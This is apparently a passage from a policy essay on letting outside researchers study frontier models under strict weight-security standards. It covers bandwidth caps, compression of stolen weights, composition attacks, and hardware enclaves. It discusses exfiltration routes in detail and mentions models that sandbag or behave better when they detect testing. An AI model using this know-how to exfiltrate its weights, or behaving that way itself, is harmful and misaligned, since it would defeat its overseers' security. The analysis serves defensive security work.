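Changing internals gets the worst ratings of any access type overall, mainly because someone could plant a backdoor or strip out safeguards, but its rating for theft is only medium. A researcher can fine-tune a model through an interface without ever seeing the resulting weights, and the company can delete the altered version afterwards. The most useful kind of deep access may therefore not be the most likely to lead to theft, since fine-tuning did more than reading activations to expose hidden abilities in the sandbagging experiment.

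These ratings are judgements that Hurel and colleagues based on published research, reported incidents and the experts' opinions, and they call them "merely indicative rather than conclusive". They concede that some of the threats are hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents. They give no probabilities and rate each access type without specifying who is attacking, so a medium rating could mean a small risk from a criminal gang and a serious one from a state. They also left out access by government regulators. Google, which supported the work, sells closed models and has a stake in how dangerous outside access looks. The paper's conclusions don't obviously favour refusing access, though, because Hurel and colleagues argue for shared rules that would let more evaluators in safely.

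### What ten more people add

Each person given access, by any route, is another target for attackers. RAND's SL3 benchmark therefore allows no more than 100 people to run their own code on the weights through an interface that restricts how much comes out, and no more than 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

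A calculation with invented numbers shows why outsiders seem to add more risk under the stricter view. If each person with access has a 0.1 percent chance per year of being compromised by an attacker, whether through a stolen login, a bribe or some other means, the chance that at least one of *n* people is compromised in a year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The calculation adds ten outsiders to a company with many insiders and to one with few.

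| People with access | Yearly chance that an attacker gets at least one |
| --- | --- |
| 200 insiders | 18.1% |
| 200 insiders and 10 outsiders | 19.0% |
| 10 insiders | 1.0% |
| 10 insiders and 10 outsiders | 2.0% |
| 10 insiders and 10 outsiders, if each outsider's chance is 1% | 10.5% |

If outsiders are as hard to compromise as the staff, they add about one percentage point to the annual risk of theft at both companies. That barely changes the total at the first company but doubles it at the second. If outsiders are ten times easier to compromise, the second company's risk grows more than tenfold. Access raises the risk by a larger proportion when security is tighter, because the company has already removed most of the other risk. This matters most to a company with a target to meet. If the target were to stay below 1.5 percent a year, the first company would miss it even without outsiders,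 while the second would miss it only if it gave them access.

The company could keep the number of people with access fixed and give some of the existing places to outsiders. If the outsiders were as hard to compromise as the employees they replaced, the total risk wouldn't change, but the company's own staff would get less work done.

The calculation assumes that one person's compromise is independent of another's, which is unlikely if all ten outsiders work for the same evaluator. If they share a network, and a single break-in with a 1 percent chance per year would expose all of them, the second company's total is about 2.0 percent instead of 10.5. Ten researchers from one well-defended organisation may be safer than ten from ten universities. The assumption is also less realistic for a state attacker, which can study everyone on the list and concentrate on the weakest, so a fixed 0.1 percent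 per person is probably too low.

The other assumption, and the one a company can do most about, is that every compromise does equal damage. An engineer who can copy the weights and an evaluator who can only send queries each count as one person in the table. Suppose instead that compromising an insider always leads to theft, but compromising an outsider leads to theft only one time in ten, because the outsider works through a restricted interface. An outsider who is ten times easier to compromise then adds no more risk of theft than an insider, and the second company's yearly chance of theft falls back to about 2 percent.

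## What would the strictest draft standard forbid an outside researcher to do?

The lower risk in that last calculation comes entirely from the restricted interface, so it matters how restricted the interface would have to be at the top security level. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) give a detailed first answer in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote version 0.1, dated March 2026, for the SL5 Task Force, the industry group that Thiergart co-leads, and drew on security staff from AI companies and government specialists.

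The strictest draft standard would forbid an outside researcher to access a protected model from anywhere except a secured building, or to write code freely on the machines that hold its weights. It would not stop interpretability research or fine-tuning, and it does not ban outsiders. The draft, written as additions to a US government catalogue of security controls, deliberately covers only requirements that take years to prepare for, such as those for buildings and chips. Later versions will add many more controls, so they may forbid things that this one does not mention.

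### A sealed network in shielded rooms

The rules protect "covered models", meaning those the company decides are capable enough to need SL5. A company could let outsiders study an older model under looser rules if it didn't classify that model as covered.

Work on covered models takes place on the SL5 Network, which is air-gapped, meaning that nothing connects it to any outside network. It contains the Weight Enclaves, smaller isolated networks that hold the weights and the machines that train, run or study the models. Each Weight Enclave occupies a single site. The rest of the SL5 Network is for work that doesn't involve direct access to the weights, including work with less sensitive models.

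All of this equipment is in Red Zones, rooms built to parts of the US intelligence agencies' standard for handling classified material. They have no windows unless a safety code requires one. Their walls muffle speech and block radio signals, and people enter through a pair of interlocking doors that prevent anyone from following an authorised person in.

The network may extend over encrypted links to several sites, including city offices. A researcher therefore wouldn't have to travel to the data centre, but would still have to work in a Red Zone. The draft doesn't specify who must own the building, so a company could in principle set up a Red Zone at an evaluator's office or a government institute. However, Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether any long-distance link can withstand a state attacker.

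### The rules from the researcher's side

The air gap prevents an outside researcher from logging in remotely or even sending the model a question over the internet. Every level of access that Charnock and colleagues propose, including black-box access, would require a visit unless an employee carried the questions in and the answers out.

Anything the researcher brings must pass through a staging area, where software checks it for content designed to attack an AI model. Such content includes jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) and other inputs crafted to make a model fail, and a safety researcher's test set may contain little else. The checks explicitly cover prompts and evaluation data. The draft has no exemption for legitimate jailbreak tests, but one could still get through, because someone at the company has to review quarantined material before clearing or rejecting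 it. Writing the attacks on site might avoid the staging area, which is for external data, but the draft treats adversarial inputs in general as malicious code.

Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding inside Weight Enclaves, which affects interpretability more than any of their other rules. Interpretability researchers often code interactively in a notebook, a tool that runs a few lines of code and shows the result before the researcher writes the next few. Under the ban, the company must test every program and sign it cryptographically before it enters the enclave, and the chips must block anything unsigned.

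That ban applies only inside the enclave. Elsewhere in the SL5 Network, people may run code that humans have not fully reviewed, as long as it runs in a confined environment. Thiergart and colleagues allow this mainly so that AI models can design and run experiments, but a visiting researcher could also run such code to analyse data that has left an enclave.

Testing and signing also mean that the company sees an evaluator's programs before they run, which weakens the evaluator's independence.

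The draft bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing in a Red Zone. The researcher would have to leave their phone and laptop outside and work on the company's wired machines. They couldn't call a colleague to look at a strange result. They might not be free to describe it after leaving either, since the draft counts a model's outputs among the assets to protect, on the grounds that a rival could use them to imitate the model.

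The draft sorts staff into five Sensitivity Levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, by what they can access. In a Red Zone, everyone except the custodians of the weights, who are at SenL-5, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout, and the company logs all their activities. This includes vendors and SenL-4 staff. Two authorised people must also be present at all times. A visit of 20 eight-hour working days would take 160 hours of escort time, or 320 if the visitor doesn't count as one of the two authorised people. The deepest access that Charnock and colleagues propose lasts longer than 20 days.

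Two people must also approve certain commands, which the company chooses, and for operations on the weights one of them must be a SenL-5 custodian. A researcher would spend much of the visit waiting for approvals if the company included every fine-tuning run, but might never encounter the rule if it included only copying or moving the weights.

The limits on outside work fit employees much better than outside researchers, who by definition have another job. At the two lowest levels, people sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept monitoring. From SenL-3 they must report foreign contacts and accept restrictions on other employment. SenL-4 adds notice of travel, and SenL-5 adds restrictions that continue after the person leaves. A professor works for a university, and a professional evaluator may be testing a competitor's model the following month. The SenL-5 restrictions could prevent the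 evaluator from taking that next job, depending on their terms, which Thiergart and colleagues leave to a separate document.

It is unclear whether an escorted visitor could avoid these limits by staying at a low Sensitivity Level. An escort allows a visitor to be in the room, but the Sensitivity Level depends on a person's access to covered models, so someone running experiments on one might need a high level even when escorted. Whether private vetting could establish that anyone is trustworthy enough for that work is a separate question.

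### One study from idea to result

Suppose a university researcher suspects that a covered model can detect when someone is testing it, and that it behaves better when it does. The researcher wants to find the sign of this detection in the model's activations, remove it, and see whether the model behaves worse.

The researcher could prepare as usual, developing the method on an open model at the university, where none of the rules apply, and writing a thousand pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair looks like a test and the other like ordinary use. Some prompts ask for dangerous help, since that is where a difference in behaviour would matter. The screening software would probably flag these, and the study would then have to wait for a human review.

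Next, the researcher explores, comparing activations for a few prompts, trying another layer of the network and following up anything odd. In a notebook, this might mean running 40 small programs in a day. If the company took one working day to test and sign each program, the same 40 would take eight weeks. These numbers are invented, but a day is not a pessimistic guess, because RAND suggests a review of at least 24 hours for any change to the code that connects to the weights, even for SL4.

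The researcher would have to redesign this step. One solution is a single general program, tested and signed once by the company, with settings for the prompts, the layer and the kind of summary to return. The researcher, working elsewhere on the SL5 Network, could then change the settings through an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another) and explore the results interactively. The draft appears to permit this, because it allows both code deployment and API access across the border of a Weight Enclave. The bandwidth cap would limit how much data could come back.

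The more a general program can do, the harder it is to show that it can't leak the weights. Thiergart and colleagues worry about composition attacks, in which someone combines permitted operations to extract data that none of them would release alone. They suggest that the chip could accept operations only in an approved order, or run only larger, combined operations that the company has already checked for leaks. Either defence would limit the researcher to experiments that somebody had anticipated. They list the feasibility of such defences for interpretability work as an open question, so the draft permits this kind of research even though its safeguards may not allow it.

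If the exploration succeeds, the researcher trains a probe to recognise the sign of testing. This suits the rules well because one signed program can do all the training inside the enclave and send out only the finished probe and its scores. Fixing a mistake takes longer than usual because the corrected program needs a new signature.

To test whether the sign causes the good behaviour, the researcher has to change activations while the model is running. If the general program includes a setting for this, they can do it the same day. Otherwise the program goes back for testing, and the company has to approve a new sequence of operations. A researcher who knew this would ask before the visit for every intervention they might want, which would make the program even harder to approve.

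The model's written reasoning would also be useful evidence, since it may include an explicit statement that the situation looks like a test. However, the draft suggests, as one optional way to save bandwidth, stripping this reasoning from answers before they leave the enclave. A company that did so would have to make an exception for the researcher or let the researcher search the reasoning with a signed program inside the enclave.

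The study could stop at the last step, when the researcher wants to take the result out. The draft has detailed rules for data that enters the network or leaves a Weight Enclave, but it describes no procedure for releasing a finding. Under RAND's SL5 benchmark, transfers out should be rare, several people review and approve each one, and the data leaves encrypted on a low-capacity device that is easy to destroy. A paper with a few graphs would fit on such a device, so the obstacle is getting permission. The draft protects research that could help an adversary build a comparable model, and a company could argue that this includes a method for finding hidden signals in activations. If the finding were embarrassing, the company would also have an interest in blocking its release.

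A second team that wanted to check the result would need its own visit, with its own escorts and approvals.

Other studies would be much easier to run. The fine-tuning test that exposed the sandbagging model Cedar needs one training example and one program, and returns a set of scores. The prompting tools that did best in the AuditBench experiment send only text, so an investigator could use them from elsewhere on the SL5 Network without running any code in an enclave. The draft therefore interferes least with the methods that have worked best so far. Open-ended exploration of activations would be the most restricted. It has a weaker record in those experiments, but it is also how researchers come up with new methods, and they can still do much of it on open models.

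### No place for evaluators yet

Thiergart and colleagues set rules for vendors and for outside developers of hardware and software, but never mention outside evaluators. This may partly reflect who took part. The Institute for Security and Technology, the non-profit that hosted the group, has a page called *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that lists decision-makers from AI companies, national security leaders, data centre operators, chip providers, security researchers and engineers. Some of them may test models for other companies, but the page does not list evaluators as a separate category.

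A later text, the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), doesn't fill the gap. This web copy of the draft, updated on 4 June, is still version 0.1, and its list of activities for Weight Enclaves still includes interpretability and fine-tuning. The vetting rule has changed, and the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* now lets companies choose between a formal partnership with government, which would use official investigations, and the private system of Sensitivity Levels. Neither option has a provision for outside evaluators.

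More changes are likely. The group's projects include the next version of the standard and prototype data centres, according to a listing for research fellows, MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*. The group also plans to measure how an air gap affects researchers' productivity, which would replace guesses like the eight weeks above with data.

Until then, a company could fit evaluators into the existing rules without violating the draft. It could treat them like vendors, who may enter a Red Zone with an escort, or assign them Sensitivity Levels, as the draft requires for outside developers. RAND's benchmarks are stricter about who may enter, because the SL4 ban on third parties carries over to SL5. The full standard may well include a similar rule.

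The omission matters more than it would in an ordinary first draft, because Thiergart and colleagues chose to begin with what a company can't add at short notice. Outside research fits that description because it needs desks in Red Zones, enough SenL-5 staff to act as escorts, and research programs that the company has tested in advance. The Task Force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. A company that hadn't made these preparations would cut off its remote evaluators on the day of the switch and have nowhere for them to work.

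### Where remote access ends

RAND's benchmarks tighten remote access in stages. At SL2, people may work with the weights from outside the company's internal network if they connect through a VPN (an encrypted link into that network). At SL3, they can read the weights freely only on an isolated network, but they may still run any code through an interface that limits how much data comes out.

RAND's SL3 interfaces offer only functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, unless output is limited. For fine-tuning, RAND suggests one function that runs inputs through the model and returns the last layer's results, and another that passes gradients back. It warns against letting people choose their own loss function, the formula that training is meant to minimise, because an engineer could use the returned values to reconstruct the weights. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators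 with the deepest access to be able to fine-tune towards any goal. This conflicts with RAND's advice for SL3, two levels below SL5, unless the company also limits output.

The large change comes at SL4, which requires every connection between the protected machines and the outside to pass through special hardware that can't run arbitrary code. This hardware supports only a simple API for queries and, if necessary, for training. Any interaction outside a narrow range of familiar behaviour also raises an alert, so almost any new kind of experiment would raise one.

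At SL5, RAND would allow outside connections to the completely isolated network only when production depends on them. Everyone else would have to work on site, including, RAND expects, some interpretability researchers. Queries could continue only because RAND would put the models that answer them in separate sealed devices. These devices would allow fine-tuning within fixed limits but would not let researchers read activations.

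| What a person could do remotely | RAND SL3 | RAND SL4 | RAND SL5 | Draft SL5 standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Send queries | Yes | Yes, through special hardware | Yes, to a sealed device | No |
| Fine-tune | Yes | Only if the company considers it necessary | Yes, to a sealed device, within fixed limits | No |
| Run their own code on the weights | Yes, with limited output | No | No | No |

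(The table shows what the technical rules allow, leaving aside RAND's policy on third parties. "Remotely" means from outside the company's secured sites.)

SL4 is the first level at which outside researchers cannot log in remotely and run code on the weights. Every RAND level allows remote queries, and only the Task Force's draft forbids them. An outside researcher who mostly reads activations would lose more between SL3 and SL4 than between SL4 and SL5.

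Neither document proves that these restrictions are necessary, and nobody has yet tested an SL5 site against a capable attacker. Both documents record what specialists think it would take to stop a state attacker. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would greatly reduce productivity and collaboration, which surely include limits on remote work.

### Models that the public also uses

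An air-gapped network can't serve customers. The government catalogue requires organisations to keep any publicly accessible parts of a system on separate subnetworks, and Thiergart and colleagues mark this requirement "not applicable" because the SL5 Network has none. They write mainly for a company whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself, and they expect the value of such a model to come increasingly from that internal work rather than from sales to customers.

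If the company also wants to sell access to the model, it needs a second copy of the weights outside the air gap, on machines that the public can reach. RAND points out that comprehensive security around one copy doesn't help if a thief can steal another that is less secure. The weights would be only as secure as the public copy, however much the company had spent on the SL5 Network.

RAND's sealed devices are meant to solve this problem, but RAND knew of no working version and left several design questions open. These include whether one device should be able to copy the weights to another, since a company serving millions of people needs many devices, and how to stop someone from gradually reconstructing the weights from the answers and gradients. RAND did not think that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable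 state.

How this affects an outside researcher depends on how the company uses the model. If it serves a copy from ordinary machines at, say, SL3, then keeping another copy at SL5 is a poor reason to refuse deeper access. The company could let the researcher work on the SL3 copy under SL3 rules, which allow researchers to run code remotely with limited output. This would still add some risk, but to a copy that a state could probably steal already. If the company instead had working sealed devices, the researcher could query and fine-tune the model remotely but would have to visit the isolated network to see its activations.

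The hardest case, and the one the draft mainly addresses, is a model that the company never sells and uses only for its own research. Outsiders would have no remote access to it, not even the chat window that any customer gets with a public model. There would also be no millions of users who might find a fault and report it. If the company sold a weaker model, outsiders could study that one instead, though their findings might not apply to the stronger model.

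## Can a cap on outgoing data stop theft and still let results out?

A bandwidth cap on a Weight Enclave relies on the fact that the weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while most research findings would fit in an email. If the cable out of the enclave can physically carry only a small amount of data per second, a finding can leave in seconds, but the weights would take years. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* made this argument in February 2024 and pointed out that a cap wouldn't protect most things people want to keep secret, such as emails or source code, because they are far too small.

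A limit built into the hardware slows all outgoing data, including an intruder's, so it can work even if nobody detects the theft. Thiergart and colleagues intend theirs to work this way. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, no attacker can steal more than 10 gigabytes, by any method. But the limit has to cover every way out, including a drive carried out in someone's pocket.

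### What gets out in a day

A hypothetical model with two trillion weights at 8 bits each fills 2 terabytes. If outgoing data were capped at 100 kilobits a second, about twice the speed of an old dial-up modem, copying the weights out would take about five years. A thief who first compressed each weight to 2 bits would need about 15 months. Under the same cap, the company could send out about 1.08 gigabytes a day, and a 25-kilobyte report (some 4,000 words of plain text) would take two seconds.

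RAND's figures are in the same range. For this model, RAND's SL4 example of 5 percent of the weights per year equals about 25 kilobits a second, and its SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes a month equals about 150 kilobits a second. The SL5 limit is looser, but SL5 also requires several people to approve each transfer.

Activations take up much more data than reports. If a model has 100 layers and each produces 16,384 numbers of 16 bits for every token, one token's activations come to about 3.3 megabytes. The daily allowance would then cover the activations for about 330 tokens, or roughly half a page of text. The table shows the same calculation for other things a researcher might want to take out.

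| What leaves the enclave | Size | Time at 100 kilobits a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A report | 25 kilobytes | 2 seconds |
| A probe trained on one layer | 33 kilobytes | 3 seconds |
| 2,000 answers of 500 words each | 6 megabytes | 8 minutes |
| One layer's activations for 1,000 tokens | 33 megabytes | 44 minutes |
| All layers' activations for 1,000 tokens | 3.3 gigabytes | 3 days |
| A sparse autoencoder with a million features, for one layer | 66 gigabytes | 2 months |
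| A full set of gradients, at 8 bits each | 2 terabytes | 5 years |

Gradients take as long as the weights because there is one for every weight.

The researcher who suspects that a model can tell when someone is testing it has 2,000 prompts of 100 tokens each. These produce about 655 gigabytes of activations, which would use up the whole cap for 20 months. Activations from only one layer, at the last token of each prompt, would come to 66 megabytes and be out in an hour and a half. But finding out which layer matters is a large part of the research, and that requires the larger set of activations.

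Under the cap, any work that compares activations across many layers and tokens has to happen inside the enclave, as does training an autoencoder, working with full gradients, or doing further work with a fine-tuned copy of the model. Answers, scores, probes and small selections of activations can come out. Thiergart and colleagues suggest the same division, with systems that need a lot of data kept inside the enclave and results combined or trimmed before they leave. The cap applies at the enclave's border, so it also limits what can reach a researcher who has travelled to the site but is working elsewhere on the SL5 Network.

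Redwood Research proposed a middle zone where approved researchers would use machines next to the data centre. One limit would apply to what reaches the zone from the weights, and another to what leaves the zone for the outside world. The company could loosen the inner limit because the outer one would still restrict what a thief could take out. Redwood also suggested subsidising other heavy users of the model to work there. The SL5 Network could serve as such a zone, because the air gap already controls what leaves it, but only if the company set the enclave's own cap with research in mind.

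### How small can a thief make the weights?

The figure of 15 months assumed 2 bits per weight, but a thief might manage fewer. Companies need their compressed models to run quickly, while a thief can accept one that is useless until someone unpacks and retrains it.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, compressed small open models that started at 16 bits per weight. They measured the loss in performance with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 percent. A model with 1.5 billion weights scored 56.5 percent before compression and 54.9 percent at 1.15 bits per weight, after some retraining. The score of a model with 7 billion weights fell further, from 70.5 percent to 61.2 at 2.26 bits and 48.5 at about 1.5 bits, but that model received only a twentieth as much retraining. A well-funded thief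 would presumably retrain for longer.

Brown and colleagues also suggest that larger models may be easier to compress. The weights of Llama 3 70B stayed numerically close to the originals even when compressed to 0.1 bits each. But they did not test what the compressed model could still do, so the result gives companies reason to worry but does not yet show that anyone could steal a usable model this way.

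The next table shows how long the invented model's weights would take to leave at each degree of compression, under three different caps.

| Cap | Daily allowance | 8 bits per weight | 2 bits | 0.1 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 kilobits a second | 1.08 gigabytes | 5 years | 15 months | 23 days |
| 25 kilobits a second | 270 megabytes | 20 years | 5 years | 3 months |
| 1 kilobit a second | 10.8 megabytes | 500 years | 130 years | 6 years |

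If 0.1 bits were enough, the original cap would give almost no protection, and RAND's SL4 figure would give little more. But the company could still choose the cap in the bottom row, under which stealing the weights would take six years and more than 400 reports a day could still go out. Better compression would therefore hardly affect researchers who export reports, but it would greatly restrict those who export activations.

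These times assume that the thief can use the cable's full capacity. In practice the thief would have to hide stolen data among legitimate traffic, and Brown and colleagues assume that at most a tenth of that traffic could carry it. At that rate, a theft that would have taken 15 months takes nearly 13 years. The longer estimate depends on somebody noticing odd traffic, so a company that wants a limit to hold even when nobody is watching shouldn't count on it.

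How long a cap must delay theft is partly a guess about the future. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, reason that a model leaked over months or years may no longer be worth having by the time the thief has all of it. That seems right for most models, given how quickly new ones overtake them. Delay protects less when the model can do AI research, because even an old copy might help a state catch up, and the strongest attackers RAND considers are prepared to work for years.

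### When many people share the cap

A public service needs far more bandwidth than a research site. Brown and colleagues assume that a service on the scale of GPT-4 has about 100 million daily users, who each receive ten pages of text a day. That is 30 kilobytes per user and 3 terabytes a day in total, which is more data than the invented model's weights. A cap of 100 kilobits a second would allow enough text for 36,000 of those users. Sending each user one image a day would multiply the traffic by about fifty.

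Redwood Research hoped to close this gap by compressing the answers. A weaker model, which the company doesn't mind losing, would run both inside and outside the protected zone. Since both copies make the same predictions, the strong model would only need to send the places where its answer differs from the weak model's prediction. Redwood imagined a future model with 100 terabytes of weights writing a short book for every person on Earth. Compressed to 0.1 bits per token, the books would total 10 terabytes.

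Newer results suggest that 0.1 bits per token is optimistic. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues trained small add-ons to an open model for particular topics and used them to compress chat answers to about 9 percent of their size. That is still more than 1 bit per token. At that rate, the books would take up more space than the model that wrote them. Their open model had learned from general chat logs rather than one strong model's answers, so a company might compress answers further. Asking the model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible reduced mathematics answers to 3 or 4 percent of their size, but changed the text.

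They also tested a much more extreme method, in which a weak model (Claude Haiku) drafted an answer and a strong one (Claude Opus) replied only yes or no to ten questions about it. Depending on the test, Haiku then corrected between 7 and 72 percent of the problems that Opus could solve and it could not. These figures overstate how much ten bits can carry, because Haiku did nearly as well on the easier tests when it answered its own questions, and Opus could see the correct solution while replying. The method is interesting for serving a model under a very tight cap, but it is far from a substitute for full answers. Rinberg and colleagues also warn that a thief could use the same methods to extract more information per bit.

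Even a good limit on each user wouldn't be enough, because small leaks add up across users. A reader commenting on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* considered a leak of 128 bytes per conversation from a model of 0.64 terabytes. The theft would take more than 40 years at 10 million conversations a month, but only about five months at a billion. Leaks also add up across enclaves. If the company kept the invented model in ten enclaves, each with its own 100-kilobit cap, a thief who had broken into all ten could get the 2-bit version out in about six weeks. The company therefore has to set one total cap and divide it among all the copies.

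For a service that has to send out terabytes, checking the answers may do more to prevent theft than capping them. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues re-run prompts on a separate trusted machine to test whether the model would have produced the words the server sent. On one open model with 30 billion weights, this cut the space available for hidden data to less than 0.5 percent of the traffic. They estimate that a theft that would otherwise take one day would take more than 200 days.

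In a sealed network with no customers, outside researchers would still share the cap with the company's own staff. If ten researchers split the 1.08 gigabytes equally, each would get full activations for 33 tokens a day. A company whose AI systems run experiments around the clock would have its own uses for that bandwidth, so outside researchers would probably get whatever was left.

### Copying a model without taking the weights

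A cap does little to prevent distillation, the training of an imitation on a model's answers, because the cap lets answers through. The 1.08 gigabytes allowed each day would hold about 180 million words. According to Brown and colleagues, models distilled from answers alone have typically performed significantly worse than the original. But the studies they cite date from 2023 and 2024, which is old for a question that depends on how good both models are.

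An outside researcher adds to the risk of distillation only by taking away large numbers of answers. A report contains few, but an evaluator who took home 100,000 long answers for later analysis would have 300 megabytes of possible training material, and the cap would allow that much out in under seven hours. A company worried about this can require the evaluator to score the answers inside and export only the scores, but then other people can't check the scores because they don't have the answers.

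Querying a model can also reveal some of its weights. Brown and colleagues cite work from 2024 that recovered the exact final layer of a model through its API. If the invented model had a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that layer would hold about 1.6 billion weights, less than a thousandth of the total, and they could leave within a day and a half. The cap can't prevent this, but it limits the speed, because a thief who reconstructs weights from answers still has to get that much information through the same cable. The cap also helps against composition attacks, since even one that the company's reviewers miss can't send data faster than the hardware allows.

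An intruder who controls the machines might not need to steal the weights. They could instead run the model where it is, without the company's monitoring, and send out only the useful answers. Redwood Research lists this among its remaining concerns but considers it probably much less bad than losing the weights, since the company can end it once somebody notices.

### Secrets that fit through any cap

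A cap on outgoing data protects weights because they are large, so it does little to protect small secrets. A 256-bit encryption key would leave the enclave in less than three milliseconds. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) likewise concede that monitoring for hidden leaks may slow the theft of weights enough to matter but can't keep small secrets in.

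If an encryption key leaks, a thief could get the weights without exceeding the cap. Under the draft SL5 standard, the company uses encrypted physical media to move anything too large for the cap, which would include the weights if it wanted them in a second enclave. A thief who stole such a drive and obtained its key through the cable would have the whole model. The draft requires AI chips to store keys in a dedicated component that the host computer can't read, so protecting the weights depends on that component as well as on the cable.

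Training methods are nearly as small. A 25-kilobyte report could describe a valuable one in full, and a visitor could memorize the main idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such know-how leaks through conversations and visible screens, and the experts they consulted rated human routes as highly feasible for every class of attacker. The know-how is worth protecting because, they report, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023.

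The cap therefore protects the weights but not the information the company shares with an outside researcher, such as the training data and test reports disclosed at AL3. To stop that information from leaving, somebody has to read what the researcher takes out, and the cap helps only by limiting how much there is to read.

### Caps in use

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" (egress is outgoing traffic) around the systems that hold its weights. These controls depend more on detection than the draft standard's cap does. If unusually heavy traffic suggests a theft, security systems can block the traffic. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that it would be very difficult to steal the weights before somebody noticed, but it did not say what rate it allowed. It said that setting limits had the side benefit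 of forcing it to work out how data was leaving its systems.

Anthropic's later descriptions of the controls are modest. Its February 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 says they make the theft of multi-terabyte weights "more time-consuming and detectable", and its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview uses the same words. Both reports say the company's protections are not designed to stop state attackers with novel methods. Anthropic's experience is therefore good evidence that a company can restrict outgoing data and stay in business, but it doesn't show whether anyone can run a research programme behind a cap tight enough for SL5.

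Redwood Research's post, whose writer said he was not a security expert, put the chance that upload limits could cheaply force attackers to break into the building at about 25 percent, and the chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence at about 60 percent. These estimates were for a model that also serves customers. The odds should be better for a model that stays inside a sealed network, since far less legitimate traffic has to be let through.

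Thiergart and colleagues want each company to set the cap according to the size of its model and the attackers it expects, and they list the specific thresholds among their open questions. They say that the method assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs a company needs, and that companies for which this isn't true will need other controls. The choice of cap greatly affects outside researchers. At 100 kilobits a second, everyone behind the cap can together take out full activations for 330 tokens a day. At 1 kilobit a second, they can take out full activations for three tokens a day.

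## Would hardware enclaves hold against a state attacker?

A tight cap on outgoing data keeps most activations inside the secure environment, so studying them requires running a program where the weights are held. A hardware enclave could in principle run an outsider's program without letting anyone, including the machine's operators, read the weights.

Today's enclaves would not hold against a state that could get a person or a doctored part to the machine. In 2025, university researchers broke the main server enclaves with equipment costing less than $1,000. But an outside researcher who works through an enclave doesn't need to touch the machine. Enclaves can therefore contain much of the risk that outsiders add, even though they can't stop a state from attacking in other ways.

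### The glass-box design

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, sets out a "de facto glass-box" design that lets evaluators study a model's internals without being able to take the weights. An evaluation would go roughly as follows.

1. The company and the evaluator agree on the software. The hardware loads it and issues an attestation, a signed proof of what it is running.
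2. The company checks the attestation and then releases the key to the weights, which the hardware decrypts only inside the enclave.
3. The evaluator calls analyses from a fixed menu, the Evaluation Instrumentation Interface. These return information about the model's internal computations but not the weights themselves.
4. Each result passes an output check before the evaluator receives it.

The menu is necessary because nobody outside an enclave can watch or alter a program running inside it. Anthropic explains in a paper on confidential inference (running a model inside enclaves) that the hardware disables debugging features such as breakpoints and traces. Interpretability research consists largely of watching and altering a model while it runs, so the company has to build the researcher's tools into the approved software beforehand.

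Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed a similar system. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) lists four things an evaluator can do with it: copy out activations, change them, see which of the model's specialised parts handles each token, and compute gradients that show how changes to the input would affect the output. These would cover most research on whether a model can tell when someone is testing it. The system does not offer fine-tuning, which exposed the sandbagging model Cedar.

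The designers intend the output check to limit how much of the model anyone can extract. As with a bandwidth cap, one gigabyte of results can't reveal more than 0.05 percent of a two-terabyte model. But this holds only if all data leaves through the check, and an enclave doesn't guarantee that. *Sharing is caring* (Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) points out that enclaves protect memory and attest the code that was loaded, but neither restrict nor attest the channels through which data leaves. One misused channel is enough for a leak. The paper proposes a change to the firmware (a chip's built-in software) that would let users restrict those channels and prove to others that they had. Without that change, the company has to trust all the code inside the enclave or put a physical cap on outgoing data outside it.

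A fixed menu also makes it hard to follow up on an unexpected result. *INTCC* (2026) describes a partial solution for enclaves in general. The researcher writes code interactively on an outside machine that handles only stand-ins for the protected data. The real computation runs inside the enclave, which returns results only through approved release functions. The system can also prove that the work followed the rules without revealing the researcher's methods, which would help an evaluator keep its tests secret from the company.

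This might be compatible with the draft SL5 standard, which bans interactive coding inside a Weight Enclave but not elsewhere. However, the chips would have to accept operations in an order nobody had planned, and a composition attack requires the same thing.

### What people have run so far

Enclave evaluations already work on a small scale. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by the non-profit OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Anthropic supplied a model and the institute supplied biology questions. The enclave produced certificates proving that it had run only code both sides had approved. After setup, the evaluation took under two hours.

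In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test of a Gemini Flash Lite model against confidential benchmarks, with partners including OpenMined and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the report on this work, finds that the main bottleneck is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review, rather than the computing cost.

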